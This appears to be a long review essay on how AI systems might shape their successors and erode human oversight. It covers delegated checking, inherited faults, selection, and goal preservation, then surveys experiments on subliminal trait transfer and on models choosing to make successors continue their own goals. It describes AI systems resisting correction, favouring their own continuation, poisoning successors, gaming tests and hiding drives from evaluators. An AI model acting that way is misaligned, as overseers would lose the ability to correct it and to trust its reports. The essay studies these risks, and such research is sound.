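None of these studies measures the length of a full development cycle. PostTrainBench gives every agent ten hours, so it measures how good a model the agent can make, not how much time it saves. The Amazon system's four rounds took several weeks, and there is no record of how long its human competitors worked. METR's trials measure time saved or lost, but on tasks that take a few hours. In the experiments where agents trained a model, someone else had already done the pre-training, and nobody had to decide whether the result was safe to release.

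Researchers could measure the whole development cycle directly with small models. Several teams would each build a model from scratch and then start on its successor, with some teams randomly assigned to use AI. The length of the cycle would be the time between the two start dates. The teams could also record who made each decision about data, rewards and release. Small models train quickly, which would make the experiment affordable but might also make it overstate the time AI saves at a large company, where training runs are much longer.

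## Theoretical reasons why human influence might shrink, and the replies

Theorists have described four ways in which people could lose influence over later generations of AI systems, though shorter development cycles would not by themselves cause that loss. People could delegate the choices that matter, faults in one system could carry over to the next, competition could favour drives that nobody wanted, or an AI system could deliberately pass on its own drives. Only the last of these requires an AI system to have aims for its successors. A developer could block any one of the four and still lose influence through another.

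### Delegation

Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults. An engineer who reads training code every day sometimes notices a badly designed reward while looking for something else, but loses that opportunity as soon as one agent writes the code and another checks it. Expertise fades more slowly, because experienced engineers remember for years how training works, but their replacements may never learn it.

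These losses reduce human influence only if some of the delegated work affects drives and no other kind of checking makes up for the missing human attention. AI systems are the obvious substitute for human checkers, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem, and add that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

Hendrycks argues that people might stop checking an AI system's work even while they still know how. At first, a company checks the system's output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needed correcting, the checks look like a waste of money and the company drops them. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, because the system has done well so far.

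A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. An AI system that makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks in a row. If a company then gave it 100,000 unchecked tasks, it would make about 1,000 serious mistakes. Its successor may also behave differently, but a busy company may be tempted to treat the old system's good record as if the new one had earned it.

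The best reply is that a few choices about goals may matter more than many choices about code. Suppose that building a model takes 10,000 decisions, and that 20 of them settle what counts as good behaviour, how graders score it and which test results would block a release. If people make those 20 and AI systems make the rest, people make only 0.2 per cent of the decisions but may have lost very little influence. Ministers similarly set tax rates without processing tax returns. Delegation might even increase people's influence by giving them more time for those 20 decisions. Chan and colleagues accept that AI systems could also speed up safety research.

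This reply holds only if people can tell in advance which decisions belong among the 20, and training does not always make that clear. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how risks persist in systems that improve themselves, cites studies in which training a model on a narrow task changed its behaviour well outside that task. Choosing coding exercises can look purely technical and still affect a model's drives.

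People also have to check whether training produced the goals they chose, which takes a great deal of engineering skill even though writing the goals down takes little. The reply is therefore strong against arguments that simply count the decisions AI systems make, but much weaker against the worry about lost expertise.

### Inherited faults

Gong and colleagues illustrate how bad behavior can pass from one model to the next with an example of two coding agents that discover the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, so later models don't inherit it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores highly for finishing the task, and uses it again in later work. A new model trained on records of that work may learn the shortcut too.

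They describe a round of improvement in which an updater proposes changes, an evaluator helps decide which to accept, and the changed system becomes the starting point for the next round. A bad skill affects the tasks that use it, while a fault in the procedure for admitting new skills can affect everything the system learns from then on. If developers revise the evaluator using outputs it has already approved, its blind spots may get worse with each round.

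A fault can persist in an agent's stored memories and tools, in a model's weights, in the tests, or even in hardware. For example, an AI system might repair a chip design in a way that passes every functional test but weakens an access restriction. Later designs that reuse the component would have the same weakness. Such faults can arise without an attacker, as when an agent summarises a strategy that worked but leaves out the conditions that made it safe. Deleting the summary does not help much once other skills and training data have been built on it.

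Chan and colleagues also consider a deliberate version, in which a misaligned system "poisons" the development of its successor. Accidental inheritance needs only the weaker assumptions that a fault gets into something the next system is made from, that it affects drives and not just competence, and that nobody catches it in time.

Ordinary software inherits bugs too, but people usually write tests for it that are independent of the code. When one AI system makes both the training data and the tests, they may share blind spots. If two tests each miss 10 per cent of faults and their failures are unrelated, 1 per cent of faults will get past both. If the same system wrote both tests and they miss the same faults, up to 10 per cent will.

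One reply is that these channels carry good behaviour as well as faults, and that developers can control what passes through them. Gong and colleagues recommend making security checks part of the decision to accept a change, so that a high score on the task is not enough. They also recommend testing successive versions with the same evaluator under the same conditions, so that a rise in the risk score reflects a change in the system rather than in the standard. Records of which data, tools and models went into each system would help developers trace a fault to its source.

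These measures have drawbacks. A developer that deletes everything built on a bad memory may lose useful abilities, and a fault spread across a model's learned numbers may be impossible to remove cleanly. But the argument that faults accumulate is also incomplete. Gong and colleagues say that much of the research they survey demonstrates individual failures, not a build-up over successive generations. Even if several successors share a fault, they may all have learned it from the same outside data instead of inheriting it from one another, so tests of inheritance have to rule that out.

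### Selection

Natural selection can change a population of AI systems even if no single system changes its drives. Hendrycks bases this part of his argument on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. For AI systems, they are:

1. **Variation:** systems differ from one another, for instance in their goals or their ability to plan.
2. **Retention:** later systems tend to resemble earlier ones.
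3. **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

Fitness here means only how widely a design is copied, imitated or reused. Retention does not require exact copying. Hendrycks notes that even developers who train a model from scratch reuse successful designs, data and training environments.

The Price equation, named after the evolutionary theorist George Price, expresses the effect of selection from one generation to the next. In the form that Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

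change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait a system has, w is its fitness relative to the average, and Δz is the difference in z between the system and its successors. The first term, the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term, the fitness-weighted average of Δz, is the effect of transmission, meaning any systematic difference between systems and their own successors.

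In a hypothetical example, two variants of an AI agent are equally common. One always obeys the law, and the other breaks it when it is unlikely to get caught. In each generation, companies reuse the rule-breaker 1.2 times as often as the law-abiding variant, and each variant's successors behave just as it did. If z is 1 for the rule-breaker and 0 for the other, average z is the rule-breaker's share of the population. If the law-abiding variant's rate of reuse is 1, the average rate is 1.1, so w is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, for the rule-breaker and about 0.91 for the law-abiding variant. The covariance is about 0.045 and the transmission term is zero, so the rule-breaker's share rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in one generation. After ten generations, the rule-breaker is about 6.2 times as common as the law-abiding variant, whose share has fallen to about 14 per cent.

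The small advantage in reuse was enough to cause the change in this example, although no system became worse and no developer decided to favour law-breaking. But the example assumes that advantage. The Price equation cannot show that such an advantage exists because, as Gardner explains, the equation is an identity that follows from its definitions, not a prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in general terms.

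Hendrycks writes that evolution by natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", which leaves its intensity and direction open. Selection will favour whatever makes companies reuse a system, which could be obedience, honesty or low cost as easily as a willingness to break rules.

Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selection to favor bad traits. An agent that can break a rule has more options than one that cannot, so it will sometimes do better. A system that is hard to switch off stays in use longer. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that really is. He expects strong selection if there are many different AI systems, if they adapt quickly and if companies or countries compete intensely.

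Hendrycks calls the resulting AI systems "selfish", a term he uses broadly. He counts a behaviour as selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. By this standard, an AI system that leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it did exactly what its developer wanted. Evidence that selection favours selfish systems in this sense would therefore not show that the systems' drives had departed from people's intentions.

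#### Developers as selectors

Developers also decide which systems to keep, so they can select for safety. Suppose they test every copy of the rule-breaker before reuse and discard the ones they catch breaking the law. If they catch one in six, the rule-breaker's advantage disappears, because 1.2 × 5/6 is 1. If they catch more than that, the law-abiding variant spreads instead.

Developers can also retrain the systems they keep, which changes the transmission term. If retraining made one in twelve of the rule-breaker's successors law-abiding, transmission would lower the rule-breaker's share by as much as selection raised it, and the two variants would stay equally common. Developers can therefore stop a modest selective advantage with imperfect tests or imperfect training, as long as one or the other is effective enough in every generation.

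Retraining also matters for the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, which Hendrycks gives in an appendix. In this version, the trait itself must help explain why some systems spread more, and successors must not differ from their predecessors in a consistent direction. Post-training that pushes every new model towards the same intended behaviour violates the second condition. The strict conditions are sufficient for selection but not necessary, so competition could still favour bad traits despite the retraining, but we can't conclude from the conditions alone that those traits will spread.

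Hendrycks doubts that developers can select freely. A company that rejects a profitable but unscrupulous system may lose customers to one that accepts it, and once a system is part of important services, removing it may cost too much. In his view, people mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection. This is a good reason not to assume that a company can use all the powers it formally has. But if every choice by a developer counts as natural selection, so does a decision to hold back a model that exceeds its authority, and that decision selects against rule-breaking.

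A harder problem for developers is that tests also favour rule-breaking systems that can pass them, so testing selects for safety only as far as developers can recognise safe behaviour. In the example, a rule-breaker that passed every test would keep its full advantage of 1.2 while those that failed disappeared. Developers could then see the rate of detected law-breaking fall while the real rate rose.

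#### Whether values and competition stay linked

In the long run, selection could stop favoring some drives over others. A sufficiently capable system could compete without valuing competition. It could do whatever a more ruthless rival would do, gather resources, and use them later for what it cares about. Systems with very different values would then behave alike while competition lasted, so none of those values would spread at the others' expense.

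However, a system that plans to act on its values later has to check that its successors will still share them, which takes time and resources. A system that accepts almost any powerful successor can skip the checks and expand faster. For example, if two lineages start out equal and checking lowers one's growth factor by 10 per cent in each generation, its share of their combined size falls from half to about 26 per cent after ten generations. Competition would then favour systems that are somewhat careless about their successors' values, and drives would keep changing.

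Hendrycks calls the extreme case of the link between values and competition "fitness convergence". In this scenario, systems that value anything besides their own spread lose to those that don't, until the successful ones value only spreading. This follows only if other values always put a system at a disadvantage and nobody restrains the competition. The link would weaken if checking successors required few resources, or if developers and governments limited how far an unchecked system could expand. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard it is for any designer, human or artificial, to give a successor the right values.

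### Deliberate transmission

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most systems with goals will try to protect those goals from change. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent has a reason to resist the alteration, because its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve. The same reasoning applies whatever the agent's goals are.

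By the same reasoning, an AI system that builds its successor has a motive to pass on its own goals. This reduces human influence only if the system cares about what happens after it is replaced, can shape its successor's training, and has goals that differ from what people intended. If its goals are the intended ones, protecting them helps people at first. But people who later change their minds, or find that they described their intentions badly, would face a system that resists correction.

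Omohundro's argument also conflicts with part of Hendrycks's. A system that protects its goals would cause less drift, whereas Hendrycks expects later generations to depart increasingly from the original design. Both could be partly right if goals drift while systems are too weak to control what their successors value, then stop changing once a system can control it. The resulting goals would be stable, but they would depend on when the drift stopped rather than on what people wanted.

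#### The difficulty of trusting a successor

An AI system that aims to pass on its goals may lack a way to do so. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies an idealised agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goals. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking each of its future actions, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

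The agent can't approve a successor that uses the same system of logic, because it can't prove in general that its own kind of proof is reliable. According to a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb, a system of logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, but that successor would need a weaker one still for its own successor, so reasoning power would fall with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described partial ways around the obstacle but no complete solution.

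Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe a related difficulty in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). An agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent successor will do, because that would require being as intelligent as the successor. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds. A person can be confident that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves, but this confidence depends on knowing that the program's goal is to win, and a new AI system's goal is in doubt.

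Both papers describe agents that reason by formal proof, but today's models do not use formal proof before they help to train a successor. They and their developers rely on tests, which give degrees of confidence rather than certainty, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. The practical problem is that a more capable successor may meet situations the tests did not cover, or may recognise the tests and behave differently outside them.

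#### An AI system that holds back

Peter Salib, a law professor, is more hopeful. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI system might refuse to build a more capable successor if it understood the danger. People have reason to fear building systems more capable than themselves because they do not know how to give those systems the right goals. An AI system with goals of its own would face the same alignment problem with its successor.

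How far this holds depends on what would happen if the system refused. Suppose that an AI system expects to achieve 60 per cent of what it wants if nobody builds a successor. A successor with the same goals would achieve all of it, and one with different goals would achieve none. The system should then build the successor only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that it can pass its goals on. But suppose that if the system refused, a rival would build a successor and leave it with only 10 per cent of what it wants. The system should then go ahead if it is more than 10 per cent sure. Competition among AI systems could therefore push them into the race that Salib assumes they would avoid, much as it pushes companies today.

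The problem may also be easier for an AI system than for people, because the system can examine its own workings or make a successor that closely resembles it. A system without long-term goals would have no reason to hold back and might build whatever its developer asked for. Salib's argument applies mainly to systems that already have goals of their own. If those systems did hold back, development would slow down and people would have more time, but people would not regain the power to set the systems' goals.

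#### A guarantee that each system passes on

If AI systems can refuse to build successors, people might use refusal to protect their own choices. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a narrow use of refusal, which is to help the United States convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to build AI systems that reliably refuse to help with such an attack. But a system that refuses might still help develop another system that would not refuse.

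Patell and Guest suggest a scheme in which each system helps build its successor only if the successor will have the same guarantee. If the first system has the guarantee and each system follows this rule, every later generation should have it too. The scheme could in principle also protect other drives that people choose.

The guarantee would have to be extremely reliable. If each handover had a 99 per cent chance of preserving it and nobody repaired failures, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving 35 handovers. At 98 per cent, the chance would be about 49 per cent. The scheme also fails if someone can use people or other AI systems to build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. They add that outsiders would find it very hard to confirm that there are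 no secret systems. They consider making even one system refuse reliably an unsolved problem, and expect that making refusal last across generations will be harder still.

A permanent guarantee would bring dangers even if it worked. Developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and the guarantee would deliberately remove some of that ability, because it protects people's first decision about the system's drives by giving up later ones. Patell and Guest warn that the method could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles as effectively as good ones.

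The guarantee could instead be that people will always be able to correct the successor. That would avoid fixing the rest of its drives, but it would still have to specify who may correct it, and a bad choice of people could also last.

### Drift and correction

All four routes can produce value drift, but none determines how far a system's drives will move from people's intentions. A simple calculation helps to show what that distance depends on. It treats a system's intended drives as a quantity that starts at 100 per cent and loses 2 per cent of what remains with each generation. If nobody restores any of the loss, about half is left after 35 generations, since 0.98^35 is about 0.49.

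Now suppose that people test each generation and close part of the gap before they build the next. If g is the gap after one generation, d is the share lost per generation and c is the share of the gap that people close, the gap after the next generation is

(1 − c) × (d + (1 − d) × g)

The gap stops growing when each generation's correction removes as much as the drift adds. With d at 2 per cent, it settles near 2 per cent if people close half the gap each generation, and near 15 per cent if they close only a tenth. The table gives the gap in per cent after each generation's correction.

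| Correction in each generation | After 10 generations | After 35 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 51 | 100 |
| A tenth of the gap | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Half of the gap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half at first, then a tenth less effective each generation | 6 | 28 | 100 |

Hendrycks's millions of generations would make almost no difference in the second and third rows, where the gap has reached or nearly reached its limit after 35. The number of generations matters greatly if correction is missing or keeps getting weaker. The last row represents the worry about lost expertise. People start with the same ability to make corrections as in the row above, but after 35 generations the gap is about 14 times as large and still growing.

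Faster cycles affect the result by limiting how much correction fits into each one. Suppose a developer who used to close half the gap in a year now builds six generations a year and can close only a twelfth of the gap in each. If every generation still loses 2 per cent, the gap settles at about 18 per cent instead of 2. But if the same yearly change is spread across the six generations, so that each loses a third of a per cent, the gap settles at about 3.5 per cent.

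The calculation's 2 per cent is arbitrary, because nobody has measured how much drift occurs per generation. The calculation also treats drives as a single quantity, but losing one important part, such as a willingness to let people intervene, could matter more than losing many others. Drift could also come suddenly, partly cancel itself out, or speed up as systems become more capable. Developers sometimes start again from their original written intentions, which could remove inherited drift all at once, although an AI grader's reading of those intentions might bring some of it back.

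Correction in this model also requires people to see the gap. A system that conceals its drives could leave them believing they had closed half of it when they had closed none. The model also assumes that people's intentions stay fixed, though people may revise them for good reasons. They may also lower their expectations as they get used to what AI systems do. The gap they measured would then shrink even though the systems had come no closer to what people first intended.

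## Experiments on what later systems take over from earlier ones

Several experiments have examined parts of how one AI system could shape the drives of the next. In some, researchers trained one model on another's output and checked which traits it picked up. In others, they asked models how they would build a successor, or gave an agent written values and had it improve the same program many times.

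### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, published in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps:

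1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as the continuation of a number sequence.
3. They train the student on these requests and the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as which animal it likes best.

The student never sees the instruction that gave the teacher its trait. Cloud and colleagues also discarded every number sequence that broke the required format, so that no words could reach the student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Students sometimes picked up the trait anyway. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of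 course!" as an example of how such a student might answer.

The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. It mostly failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the numbers, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes. So the sequences seem to affect only a student that resembles the teacher, and they probably do not contain a message about cats that any model could read.

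#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), then under certain conditions, learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject moves the student's weights in much the same direction as the teacher's moved.

An imaginary model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Suppose its liking for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so a + b also becomes 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match the teacher's numbers. The usual training method adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and both weights affect the numbers equally, so the student ends up with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.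 It writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for owls, although nothing in its training data concerned owls.

If the student's preference for owls depended on a third weight that had no effect on the numbers, the same training would leave that preference at zero. Models that start from different weights may well organise what they learn differently, so a change that produces the trait in one model may not produce it in another.

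The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the model's output. The teacher's output changes by about JΔ. If the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. If Δ was a training step that strengthened the trait, the student's step also strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. The argument covers only small steps and requires both models to have the same J, which is why the shared starting weights matter.

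#### How general the effect is

Researchers disagree about how often this transfer would happen outside the original experiments. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on instead. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in its training and 12.9 per cent without it, compared with a baseline of 8.9 per cent.

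Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights. To find out which similarities between teacher and student matter, they also trained thousands of students. The table shows some results for Pythia, a family of small open models. A student counts as showing clear transfer if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group.

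| Teacher and student | Students with clear transfer (per cent) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it was usually weak in those cases. The results come mostly from models with 160 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones.

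Tang and colleagues also cast some doubt on the shuffling result. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, each appearing as often as it did in the teacher's answers. These random sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Some of the signal can therefore be how often each number occurs, which a developer could detect and remove.

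Other kinds of training give developers less to filter. In on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student writes the text itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences also pass to the student through this method. When they excluded animal names from those probabilities, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not stop.

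Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, as they do when a company makes a new release by repeating only the post-training. If the company also trains the new model on the old one's answers, checking those answers for bad content may not be enough to prevent transfer. A company that pre-trains a new model from scratch has less reason to worry about this kind of transfer.

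#### Traits that matter more than a favourite animal

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex traits can pass through unrelated data too, including an agent's tendency to hack in a task. Students in the control groups hacked in at most 7.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model before training on number sequences, so this training does not by itself make a model hack more. On another task, predicting the output of a small random neural network, students showed a significant effect only with the teacher's probabilities, and still did worse than the teacher.

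*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up other traits similar to their teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. For instance, a student whose teacher loves emerald might come to favour another shade of green, and a test for emerald alone would miss this.

It is also unclear whether students in the animal experiments acquired a preference at all. The teachers always liked the animal in question, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls may have gained a preference for owls or only the concept of an owl. Experiments with teachers that dislike owls would help distinguish the two. Until researchers settle this, the animal experiments are weaker evidence about drives than about what models tend to mention.

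### One trait over ten generations

Vo and colleagues repeated the procedure over ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples to prefer owls, had it write 30,000 number sequences, and kept those that contained only digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences, and each later generation was another fresh copy trained on numbers from the one before, so only the first model was trained on text about owls.

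That model mentioned owls every time the researchers asked it to choose an animal. Its first successor did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first successor, each generation mentioned owls on average about 10 per cent less often than the one before, so the rate halved roughly every six or seven generations.

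The imaginary two-weight model may explain the large first loss. Its first student keeps only the half of the trait that the numbers carry, but it writes the same numbers as the teacher, so later students lose nothing more. Real models seem to behave partly like this, with a large loss at the first step and smaller ones afterwards.

The experiment also showed that testing models without their standard system prompt can miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction that owl training had shifted the teachers' activity. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original Qwen model made it mention owls, even without the prompt.

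These results come from three lineages, and the researchers chose two of the starting models because unusually many of their answers passed the filter. A randomly chosen starting model could give a different rate of decay. In another lineage, the starting model answered mostly in words, so very few of its answers passed the filter and the trait did not pass on.

Vo and colleagues describe a similar study by Roe and colleagues, who let the traits appear openly in the training text. Seven traits faded or held steady over repeated rounds, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This is some evidence that inherited faults don't build up by themselves. For a fault to spread while the models stay useful, something may have to favour it, such as a grader that rewards it or customers who prefer it.

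In both studies, every generation began as a fresh copy of the same model. No model was more capable than its predecessor, and none decided how to train the next.

### What models say they would do with a successor

Subliminal learning does not require a model to have any aim for its successor. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked whether a model's idea of itself affects how it would set up a successor. They trained five open models (gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma) on different accounts of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, its whole model family, its objective, or its stable preferences. This produced 25 variants, five per model.

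Each variant learned from 1,200 short dialogues whose answers defined the self and the conditions under which it would continue or end. For example, a model that learned to identify with its weights learned that it would end when those exact weights no longer existed anywhere. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, and had Claude Opus 5 check every dialogue. If the variants then chose differently, they could not have copied those choices from the examples.

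Training changed how the models responded to proposals to alter them. Models that identified with their preferences rejected a replacement of those preferences 24 percentage points more often than untrained models. Models that identified with their objective rejected a new objective only 8 points more often. Such refusals would reduce people's ability to change a system's drives later, but the models were allowed to refuse in these scenarios because the operator had asked for their approval and left the decision to them.

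#### Continuation, subordinate or independent

In the first successor scenario, the model is developing a more capable successor on its own. The operator will retire the old model but keep a backup. The old model then chooses one of three ways to train the successor: as its own continuation, as a separate individual that puts the old model's instructions before the operator's, or as a separate individual that follows the operator. The table gives the average percentage of answers for each choice.

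| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Puts the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Objective | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Stable preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

The increase is large only where the model identified with something a successor could share. A successor has different weights and runs as a different process, but it can belong to the same model family or keep the same objective or preferences.

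The untrained models chose continuation in 4 per cent of their answers. Nearly all of those answers came from gpt-oss, which chose it 19 per cent of the time and often refused to choose at all. Muse Glimmer chose it in 2 per cent of its answers, and the other three models never did. After training on the family idea, every model chose it much more often, from 35 per cent for Gemma to 60 per cent for DeepSeek, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one model.

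Hao and Ho write that the models made their successors continuations of themselves "against the operator's instruction". The scenario they printed contains no such instruction. The operator has requested a successor and the model is deciding how to configure it, but nothing indicates which option the operator wants. The results therefore show what these models chose when people left the choice to them, not how often they would disobey. They are still relevant to a company that delegates such choices without specifying what it wants.

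#### Passing on an idea of the self

In the second scenario, the model prepared training data for its successor from six groups of demonstrations, each expressing a different idea of the self. It could use all six equally or raise one group to half of the data. The trained variants raised the group that matched their own idea of the self in 67 to 88 per cent of answers, depending on the idea.

The simplest explanation is that each variant chose the familiar option, because the matching option repeated an idea from its training. Models that identified with a single running process chose their own group in 69 per cent of answers, even though no successor could be that process.

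The third scenario was designed to distinguish a wish to spread an idea from a wish to continue what the idea refers to. A model chose whether its successor would keep, say, the current objective or get a new one, and separately whether to train the successor to identify with whichever objective it had. Variants that identified with their family, objective or preferences kept the current one in 94 to 98 per cent of answers. They chose a different one and trained the successor to identify with it in only 2 or 3 per cent. Hao and Ho conclude that these models used the idea of the self as a means of continuing themselves.

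This conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest, because untrained models also kept their current preferences in 98 per cent of answers. Hao and Ho asked three of the models the same question about an unrelated system's successor, and the trained variants often answered similarly. The gpt-oss variant that identified with its objective kept the old objective in 94 per cent of answers for its own successor and 96 per cent for the unrelated system's. A habit of leaving settings alone would explain this as well as self-continuation would. The results for Muse Glimmer are better evidence that a model has a special concern for itself. The variant that identified with its preferences kept them in 95 per cent of answers for its own successor, but kept the unrelated system's preferences in only 72 per cent.

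Hao and Ho used LoRA and trained each variant only once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary between training runs. They also note that further training might remove the effect.

### Training text about how AI systems behave

Models can also learn what to do with a successor from text about other AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. These documents were about 1 per cent of the training data.

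Six existing AI models wrote the documents, which included research papers, news articles and film plots. The new models therefore learned partly from earlier ones, but people had decided what the documents should teach.

The researchers then tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either give the successor the goals that the developers specified, or make it loyal to the old system's goals while it appears aligned to evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress.

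The table shows what percentage of the time each version chose the misaligned action before post-training. It separates questions with matching made-up documents from those without.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

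Each figure is an average over many topics, including deception and the pursuit of power, so none gives the rate for the successor question alone. The right-hand column is better evidence that a general tendency changed, because the models had not read made-up documents about the situations in those questions. Documents about good behaviour worked almost as well on those questions as on the others, but documents about bad behaviour had no effect on them.

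The difference remained after identical post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a fault in the text that one model writes would not necessarily make the next model worse.

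Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of pre-training reduced misaligned answers to 15.2 per cent after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when the researchers added them throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model without repeating all of pre-training. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results support the view that people can keep considerable influence by choosing a small part of the data. An AI system that chose the data instead could have the same influence. However, a model may have learned which answer a well-behaved AI system would give without becoming more likely to act that way. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, which leading companies now use heavily in post-training and which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

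### Values written into an agent's instructions

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had to improve a program for a given task over repeated rounds. Each round started from the code and notes saved in the last one, and the agent had no other memory of earlier rounds. The agent received a short value statement on how to choose its next change.

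The four statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Under openness to change, the agent was to prefer bold transformations to small, safe ones, and under conservation the reverse. The other two were self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Liang and colleagues compared all four with a control that had no values and with irrelevant text of similar length. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product records and playing a version of Tetris. The agent completed ten separate runs for each task and statement, each with fifteen rounds of up to 30 minutes.

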